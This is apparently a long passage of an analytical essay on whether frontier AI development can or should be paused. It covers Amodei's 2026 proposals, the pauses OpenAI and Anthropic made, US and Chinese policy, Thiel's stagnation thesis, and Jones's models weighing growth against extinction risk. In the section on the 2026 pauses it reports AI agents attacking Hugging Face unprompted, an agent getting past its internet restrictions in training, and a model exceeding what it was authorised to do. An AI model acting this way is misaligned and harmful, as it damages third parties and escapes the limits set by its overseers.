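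Amodei's defence of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is more ambitious than the replaceability argument. He hoped the company would reduce the total risk by showing that responsible practices were possible, which other companies would then copy. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He calls this process a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

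Amodei is not a neutral judge of how well this has worked, and rivals may copy the practices that are easy to adopt while ignoring those that would slow them down. His account also weakens the replaceability argument. If Anthropic has that much influence over its competitors, it should also have some influence over how fast they go. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. In another model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competitors slow only part of the way.

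### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Quartz reported that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticised him for insisting that pushing forward was the only option.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had already said in January that he would prefer a mutual slowdown,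 so proposing one in September was not a complete reversal.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but an earlier pause could also have given governments a head start on the measures Amodei now wants: embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees), common limits on how fast companies in democracies develop AI, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

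Anthropic committed only to the first of these, and Umoh observed that the limits on speed depend on the whole industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while they waited for laws. Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators at OpenAI too. If they work, these evaluators could provide information that would help firms trust each other to slow down.

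In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Yet he continued to call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He also thinks the people who build AI can change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice. He is therefore not a fatalist about the outcome, and his proposals for slowing down are hard to reconcile with fatalism about development.

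Amodei does not adequately explain why a pause would be "infeasible". Both a pause and a legal speed limit would require inspectors, penalties and some way to deal with China. It may even be easier to check that a company has stopped training large models than that it is training them slowly enough. A pause would cost companies more, so it might collapse sooner, but this is a difference of degree. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The risk that an authoritarian state would build it first would remain even then, so he evidently does not think that this risk always justifies continuing.

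### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened this promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change protects a careful company from falling behind a reckless one. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted this policy, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. A promise to stop if the others stop, which Hassabis and Amodei had seemed to favour a month earlier, would at least allow all the companies to stop together.

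Despite this change, both leading companies halted some of their work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

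OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use in which they operate tools, and would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

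These decisions refute the strongest version of fatalism, in which competition makes it impossible for a company to stop even briefly. OpenAI stopped even though it had rivals close behind it and a stock market listing to prepare for. The decisions also support Irving's claim that companies exaggerate how trapped they are by the race. But they are weak evidence that a long pause is possible. A company can hope to make up two lost weeks, but if it stopped for two years while its rivals continued, it would probably lose its staff and customers.

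The companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to stop. An AI agent that attacks other businesses exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens customers, so the developer benefits from fixing it. But in a race to superintelligence, most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. A company's decision to pause to protect itself is therefore weak evidence that it would pause to protect everyone else.

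Withholding a model from the public is also different from not developing it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, when he endorsed Amodei's September essay, said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, and it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to develop the next one. Of OpenAI's two decisions that month, the pause in training is therefore better evidence that someone can slow AI development.

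### Governments that refuse to slow down

A longer pause would need governments, and in the autumn of 2026 the American government did not want one. Business Today reported that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and called fears about AI a hoax in a conversation with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI. Vice President J.D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It provides for audits, but Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed.

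David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down on their own instead of asking the government to intervene. OpenAI's pauses suggest that he is partly right. But Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If the companies wait for the government while the government tells them to act, a slowdown may never happen, even though both could help bring it about.

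China has its own reasons to be suspicious. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China while it seeks an agreement. In the two-firm example, both firms get the same payoff if neither builds, but a slowdown that preserves an American lead would give China less than the United States. China may therefore prefer to race even if it takes the danger seriously.

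Grace argued in 2022 that if competition with China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Neither government has made such an offer, but in September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which might help each government learn sooner when something has gone wrong in the other's laboratories. Trump's refusal to slow AI makes a binding agreement unlikely while he is in office, but he or a successor could change that policy, just as Nixon gave up biological weapons after American governments had spent more than twenty-five years developing them.

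## Whether a world without AI would stagnate

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether AI might turn out highly intelligent but conformist. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, answered that people should try AI anyway because "the alternative is total stagnation". Without it, he said, "there's just nothing going on", according to Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*.

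Thiel argues that progress outside computing has slowed since the 1970s and that AI is the only large advance under way. If AI stops, he expects living standards to stop rising and people to fight over what there is, because they can no longer all become richer. He bases the prediction of conflict on the philosopher René Girard, who thought that people want things mainly because others want them. If Girard is right, rivalry never goes away, and Thiel concludes that only a growing supply of goods can contain it. He also expects a society without growth to become more autocratic.

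His hopes for AI are modest. He told Douthat that it was probably about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and that he was not sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said that if society had "no other vector of growth", people would be "out of our minds not to take it". Most of his case depends on the premise that society has no other source of growth.

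In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), Thiel said that apocalyptic fears about AI deserved serious attention, but that he found a totalitarian world government at least as scary. His fear of such a government is an objection to one way of stopping AI, and it would apply even if the economy could grow well without AI.

Thiel's view of stagnation may be common among people who fund technology. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, relays Thiel's claim that Eric Schmidt, Marc Andreessen and Jeff Bezos all rejected it when he debated them between 2012 and 2014, but have since moved towards it to varying degrees. Thiel took part in those debates, so he is not a neutral judge of who won them.

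### How much growth has slowed

Economists usually measure productivity as output per hour worked. In the United States it has grown at very different rates since the Second World War, according to official statistics (these averages are approximate):

| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3% |
| 2004–2019 | 1.4% |
| 2019–2025 | 2% |

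Thiel is right that growth slowed in the 1970s, but it has not kept slowing since then. It recovered for about a decade when businesses adopted computers and the internet, fell back, and has risen somewhat since 2019. The economist Robert Gordon considers the boom around 2000 temporary. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), he thinks productivity growth will at best return to its rate between 1973 and 1996. That would be about half the post-war rate, which is disappointing but well above zero.

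An income of $50,000 that grows by 0.5 percent a year reaches about $64,000 after 50 years. At 1 percent it reaches about $82,000, and at 2 percent about $135,000. People whose incomes grow at 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent therefore end up with less than half of what they would have had, but they still become richer.

Thiel could reply that these averages don't show what happened outside computing. His most literal example is travel, which became faster for centuries and then slowed down when the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) answers that this is a narrow and romantic idea of progress, because small advances often combine into large changes. Video calls, for example, have replaced some of the journeys that a faster aircraft would have shortened. They don't help people who need to cross the Atlantic quickly,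 but they make aircraft speed a poor measure of how well people can do business across an ocean.

### Why ideas have become more expensive

An economy can grow at a steady rate while progress becomes much harder, as long as it keeps adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues express this as an equation in which economic growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. In the 2020 version of their paper, they wrote that everywhere they looked, the number of researchers was rising and research productivity was falling sharply.

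The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, or about 35 percent growth a year, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Medicine shows the same pattern. Life expectancy has risen by about two years per decade since 1950, but Chicago Booth reports that the effective number of researchers had to increase almost 16-fold to produce these gains.

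Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the American economy has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Rising effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, rising effort accounted for the whole decline. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, which Nintil mentions, applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

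Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that there was never any reason to expect steady exponential growth. Chips have doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, so they are now more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling will add about as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it should be expected to take more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection makes modern researchers seem more capable, but it doesn't improve the outlook for growth. If research productivity keeps falling by 5 percent a year, it will halve about every 14 years. Research effort would then have to double every 14 years just to keep growth steady, and no country can keep doubling its number of scientists for long.

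This is a better argument for AI than Thiel's own. If growth depends on the number of researchers and the supply of people is limited, AI systems that can do research could increase that number almost without limit. Thiel instead blames stagnation on culture. Heer quotes him saying that men landed on the moon in July 1969, Woodstock began three weeks later, and "that's when progress stopped and the hippies won". In a more serious version, he told The Spectator that nuclear weapons frightened people and, after a delay, turned them against science in general.

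Heer replies that the hippies did not win, since voters chose Nixon, Reagan and Thatcher. Reagan and Thatcher cut taxes and regulation, but by Thiel's own account the stagnation continued. Heer prefers the explanation of left-wing historians such as Robert Brenner, who describe a "long downturn" of slower innovation and growth, during which falling profits led American elites to turn to finance and move industry abroad. These explanations could all be true, and growth would probably have slowed whoever won the elections, because easy ideas were gradually running out.

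The cause of stagnation affects what would help. Thiel told The Spectator that new cures and new types of nuclear power would require America to loosen its regulation of drugs and reactors. If he is right, society has another source of growth, and the condition in his argument for AI is not met. He also told Douthat that there are already plenty of smart people and that progress may be stuck for other reasons. In that case, a large supply of artificial intelligence might not help much.

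### Shrinking populations

The most serious threat to long-run growth may be that people are having too few children. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens in standard growth models when the population shrinks forever. Fewer people have fewer new ideas, so growth slows until living standards level off, while the population gradually vanishes. He calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

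In the simplest of his models, growth in income per person is proportional to the number of people. If growth starts at a rate *g* and the population shrinks at a rate *η*, income per person levels off at *e*^(*g*/*η*) times its starting value. With both rates at 1 percent a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are today. If ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the limit is lower:

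- final income ÷ current income = (1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*)

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones takes a value of about 3 from his work with Bloom, which gives a final income about 1.6 times today's. A different pair of estimates, in which extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, gives about 1.9 times.

The slowdown takes a long time. Jones writes that in these less optimistic versions knowledge would reach half its limit in 85 to 133 years, although his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. For a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, it gives about 50 to 75 years. With *β* at 3, people would be about 30 percent richer after 50 years, and growth would have fallen from 1 percent a year to less than 0.3 percent. Thiel's phrase "total stagnation" fits the distant end of this process much better than the lifetime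 of anyone now working.

Fertility has fallen since Jones wrote. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay constant without immigration. Between the 2019 United Nations figures he used and 2024, the rate fell from 1.8 to about 1.6 in the United States, from 1.7 to around 1.0 in China, from 1.6 to about 1.35 in Germany, from 1.4 to a little under 1.2 in Japan, and from 1.3 to a little under 1.2 in Italy. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75. If fertility stays near 1.5 for generations, a population eventually shrinks by roughly 1 percent a year, so the rate in Jones's example is no longer an extreme assumption for rich countries.

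The world's population is still growing, however, and the United Nations doesn't expect it to peak until the 2080s. In Jones's models, growth depends on the total population of the countries that produce ideas, since ideas spread across borders. Many talented people in India and Africa never get the chance to do research. If more of them did, the number of researchers could rise for decades even while the population of rich countries fell.

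Jones stresses that his results are not a forecast. He says that AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising despite a shrinking population, but also that deaths could fall to almost zero or that groups with many children could come to make up more of the population. Governments might also find a way to raise birth rates. Stopping the population decline would be enough to avoid the Empty Planet, because in these models a constant population keeps having ideas and living standards rise without limit, although more and more slowly if ideas get harder to find. But Jones warns against waiting, because in a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, a society that delays too long can reach a point where even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. Few governments that have tried to raise fertility have had much success, which makes AI more attractive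 as a solution, but the problem unfolds over a century.

### Advances that did not depend on frontier AI

Several important recent technologies owe little or nothing to the large AI models that companies are now building. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. In large trials, the obesity drug semaglutide reduced patients' weight by about 15 percent on average, and tirzepatide by about 20 percent at higher doses. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in 2015 and now reuses its boosters routinely.

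These examples refute the claim that nothing is going on apart from AI. Vaccines, drugs, power and rockets are the kind of physical technology in which Thiel says progress has been slow. But a list of successes can't show that progress is as fast as it used to be. A list for 1920 to 1970 could be more impressive, with antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear power, and the recent advances have not yet raised overall productivity growth to its post-war rate.

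Computing did contribute to all of them. Rockets land themselves using software, and scientists designed the mRNA vaccines from a genetic sequence they received as a computer file. This supports the argument in *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* that digital technology is more than a trivial exception to a general slowdown. It also suggests that ordinary software and specialised AI could keep improving physical industries even if nobody trained a more powerful general model.

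### Whether AI has raised growth so far

Studies of individual jobs have found that AI can raise or lower productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent, with the largest gains among beginners. In July 2025 the research group METR reported a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. A 2026 follow-up with newer tools suggested that AI sped programmers up, but METR considered the result unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

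Effects on whole firms have been smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, with no detectable effect on their earnings or hours. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, more than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

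American productivity grew by more than 2 percent in both 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s, but economists can't yet tell how much of this came from AI. Companies' heavy spending on data centres also raised measured growth, because it adds to GDP straight away even if the data centres never make anyone more productive.

None of this shows that AI will have little effect. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom they helped produce began about eight years later. Most of these studies also cover tools from 2023 to 2025, which were much weaker than those available now. But if AI has so far added little to growth, then the economy grew and incomes rose over the past few decades almost entirely without it, in conditions close to Thiel's alternative.

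### How the claim fares under each meaning of "world without AI"

Thiel's claim is most plausible for a world with no AI at all, which few people want. That world would lose the gains from existing tools and would have no artificial researchers to make up for a shrinking population. It would probably grow at about the rate of the past fifty years at first, then more slowly later in the century as the number of researchers levelled off.

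If AI stayed frozen at today's level, businesses would still take years to work out how to use it. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them. Companies could also run more copies of today's models as chips became cheaper, so AI could do more research even if no model became more capable. Growth from these sources would eventually run out, but probably not for a long time.

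The frozen world is a particular problem for Thiel's argument because he expects so little from AI. A technology on the scale of the late-1990s internet might raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade, as the internet did, and leave people about 15 percent richer than they would otherwise have been. Today's models might produce that gain without further advances. His forecast therefore supports using AI but not building superintelligence, and anyone who uses his argument to justify a risk of extinction has to assume a far more powerful technology than he describes.

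If superintelligence came later, any stagnation would last only as long as the delay. If it would raise income growth from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, a ten-year delay would leave incomes permanently about 14 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. That loss is comparable to a severe recession that never fully reverses, but a delay that prevented a catastrophe would be worth far more. If superintelligence would instead make the economy grow by 20 percent a year, as some enthusiasts expect, each year of delay would cost much more in lost income, though the people who waited would still get the abundance eventually.

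### Whether stagnation breeds conflict

Thiel's last step has some respectable support. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people become more tolerant and more committed to democracy when their living standards are rising, and less so when they are not. He thought people compare themselves with their own past and with their neighbours, so those who are getting richer worry less about who is ahead. His main examples come from American and European history. He acknowledged that the United States was an important exception during the Great Depression, when it responded with the New Deal while Germany turned to the Nazis.

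Statistical studies mostly concern sudden losses, not slow growth. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used changes in rainfall to estimate how economic shocks affected civil conflict in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the next year by about half, although other researchers have disputed this. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) examined elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent after financial crises. They did not find the same effect after ordinary recessions.

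A world that declined to build superintelligence would not necessarily have more droughts or banking crises, and there is much less evidence that slow growth alone leads to violence. Japan's income per person has grown by less than 1 percent a year on average since the early 1990s, yet the country is still a peaceful democracy with one of the lowest murder rates in the world. Growth does not guarantee peace either. The First World War followed four decades in which Europe's economies grew quickly and traded with each other more than ever before.

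Thiel himself gives a reason to doubt that a stagnant future would be violent. He told The Spectator that communism and fascism were youth movements, and that today's societies have too few young people to repeat them. An old population might produce its own versions, he said, but they would be "very low-energy". If low fertility is a main cause of future stagnation, the societies that stagnate most will also have the fewest young men, who commit most of the violence in almost every society.

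AI could also cause the kind of conflict he wants it to prevent. He expects a few big companies to capture many of the gains, and thinks AI will replace workers more than it helps them, so it "will have a zero sum feel to a lot of people". Commonweal similarly argues, from the left, that AI companies want to make people and businesses dependent on them so that they can extract value later. Friedman's argument depends on most people seeing their own lives improve. If national income doubles but most workers see no increase, they have as much reason for resentment as in a stagnant economy, and perhaps more, because they can see who got the money.

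### Whether a stagnant world would be safer

Thiel told The Spectator that the turn against science would lead to a "really lame world where nothing happens", but that it might be harder for that world to blow up. This is one of the few places where he admits that stagnation may have a benefit, though he still wants to push back against the turn against science.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that standing still is unsafe because humanity could stagnate at a dangerous level of technology, with nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens but without good defences against them. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stop halfway up and so is safest continuing to the top.

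MacAskill's argument concerns what some writers call state risk, danger that accumulates with each year spent in a given condition. Building superintelligence carries a transition risk, danger that comes from taking a technological step, however long the wait before it. Suppose a world without superintelligence has a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe each year, and that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing one but removes all other risks if it goes well. Waiting 20 years adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. Stagnation would have to last about 105 years to become as dangerous as building superintelligence immediately.

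These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is much stronger against permanent stagnation than against a delay. If 20 years of safety research reduced the transition risk from 10 to 5 percent, waiting would be safer overall. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, the risk over those 20 years would be about 18 percent, and waiting would be a mistake. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if the present is very dangerous or more time is very unlikely to make AI safer.

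The example also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. It could rise in a stagnant world, because existing technology tends to become cheaper and spread to more people. It could also fall, because a society with slow growth can still spend money on vaccines, air filtration and arms control. MacAskill's climber represents a society that needs better defences, and most of the work on those does not require a superintelligence. AI may help with some of it, but the same systems that help a scientist design a vaccine could help someone else design a pathogen.

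Economists have built formal models in which stagnation raises the total risk of extinction for reasons like MacAskill's, and some philosophers would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Thiel's argument doesn't depend on either claim. He worries about what society would be like if growth stopped. The evidence so far suggests that, for at least the next few decades, a society without AI would be much like the present one, but richer and with more old people.

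## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Living standards would probably keep rising without advanced AI, so anyone who would risk extinction for faster growth has to show that the extra wealth is worth the risk. Several economists have calculated how much risk that wealth could justify. Most imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone and has no rivals. They examine only the argument from comparison and leave races between companies to other models.

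The best-known calculation is in *The AI Dilemma*, where Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. He doesn't claim to know the answer, and in the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up". His models are useful because they show which assumptions make continuing look worth the risk.

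### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones first supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but that each year of using it carries a probability *d* of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years, *T*, to use AI. To simplify the mathematics, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once. If humanity survives, consumption per person then stays constant forever.

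The planner also needs to know how much people value being alive. Economists typically value preventing one American death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This ratio is *v*.

Suppose that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. After *T* years, a survivor's welfare is *v* + *gT*. Running the AI for one more year then has two effects:

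- it adds *g* to each survivor's welfare
- it creates a chance *d* of losing all of that welfare, which costs *d*(*v* + *gT*)

The planner should stop when the loss equals the gain, which gives *T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*. With growth *g* of 10 percent, a yearly risk *d* of 1 percent and *v* equal to 6, *T* is 100 − 60 = 40 years. By then, consumption is about 55 times its starting level, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 percent. Jones reports the same figures.

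The result is very sensitive to *d*. At 1.25 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for only 20 years, and above about 1.67 percent, the planner never starts it. Nobody can estimate the danger of AI precisely enough to tell 1 percent a year from 2 percent. So even a planner who knew exactly how people value consumption would not know whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or never run the AI.

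In this model, population size and the discount rate (how much less the planner values welfare in later years) cancel out. Future people gain from growth and lose from extinction in the same proportion as people now alive, so counting unborn people does not change the result. Whether growth justifies the extinction risk depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

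### Why more risk aversion changes the answer

Economists measure this with a number called the coefficient of risk aversion. Logarithmic welfare has a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before, and with a coefficient of 3 it is worth a quarter as much. Jones runs his model with all three, keeping growth at 10 percent and the yearly risk at 1 percent:

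| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The planner stops when a year of life is worth *g*/*d* years of consumption, whatever the coefficient. In this example, *g*/*d* is 10. People value their lives more as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With logarithmic welfare this happens slowly, and consumption must rise 55-fold for *v* to go from 6 to 10.

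With a coefficient of 2, welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption. That value reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes 4.5 years at 10 percent growth. The total risk is 4.4 percent, in line with Jones's table.

The same expression shows why the answer falls so sharply. An average American today has a welfare of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. People who already have six sevenths of the most welfare that consumption can provide have little reason to risk their lives for the rest.

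Poorer people have more to gain from growth. In a country with half of America's consumption and a coefficient of 2, the same planner would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk of extinction. The two countries would therefore disagree about when to stop even if they agreed about every fact, and the poorer country's choice would put the richer one at risk too.

In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also worries that the people who design AI may be less cautious than the average person, because very risk-tolerant entrepreneurs may be more willing to take these gambles. But in his model, even with logarithmic welfare, anyone who consumes more than 55 times the American average, or about $2.2 million a year, already values a year of life at more than ten years of consumption and should not want to run the AI at all. So a billionaire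 who favours the gamble is probably not trying to raise his own living standards. He may care about other people's, or he may want something that money can't yet buy, such as a much longer life.

### A single gamble, and longer lives

Jones's other model is closer to how people usually talk about p(doom). AI either kills everyone when society first adopts it or proves safe and speeds up growth permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. Jones then calculates the risk cutoff, which here is a one-time probability of extinction:

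| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7 percent. People can gain at most a seventh of the maximum welfare, and ordinary growth would give them about half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so AI would add only the other half, or about 7.1 percent of the maximum. If Musk's figure of 10 to 20 percent for AI "going bad" referred to extinction, the risk would be too high for this planner but acceptable to one with nearly logarithmic welfare.

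The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar cutoff without an economic model. In a 2023 blog post, written while he worked on AI safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 percent. His figure doesn't confirm Jones's, because he was weighing the risk against knowledge rather than wealth, but it shows that someone can be enthusiastic about what AI might discover and still accept only a small risk.

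Longer lives change the result much more than extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises to 200 years and the cutoff for a coefficient of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. With the same drop in the death rate but growth still at 2 percent, the cutoff would be about 26 percent.

An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra television does. Jones describes deaths from disease and deaths from AI as "in the same units" because the person dies either way, so a planner can trade one directly against the other. Bostrom's cutoff of about 97 percent follows the same reasoning but assumes a much larger gain in lifespan.

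Someone who accepts a high risk of extinction for the sake of medical advances has to assume that only the dangerous AI could deliver them. If a safe, specialised medical AI could also halve the death rate, the planner would be risking extinction only for faster growth, and the cutoff would fall from 29 to about 4 percent.

Jones's model counts unborn people, because it adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, though it discounts later dates. If the planner hardly discounts the future, the cutoff for infinite consumption with a coefficient of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more that the planner cares about. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in discounting raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent.

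Much of the 91 percent figure comes from a technical assumption. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a very patient planner counts an enormous number of additional people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births per year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. Concern for future people can therefore favour taking the risk, but only if refusing AI now means refusing it forever. If society could build it more safely a century later, nearly all of those future people would get the longer lives anyway.

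Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. His planner also regards a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would choose a lower cutoff.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk below the cutoff is still worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI higher, so he asks whether society should spend at least as much to reduce it.

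The value of life gives a more direct estimate. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. If the danger is spread over two decades, it is worth spending about 5 percent of GDP each year, provided that the money would remove the risk.

Spending might not eliminate the risk of extinction, so Jones assumes it can reduce only part of it. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower this to 0.75 percent. Because he is unsure of every input, he runs ten million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and how much of the risk spending could remove and how quickly.

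The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of them but zero in another third, either because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. The main uncertainty is therefore whether safety research works. Jones thinks spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year in the United States, is easy to justify.

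These figures do not count people who are not yet born. When Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one, average spending rises to 18.4 percent. Counting future people always favours caution here, unlike in the 91 percent example, because the planner is no longer choosing whether to have AI.

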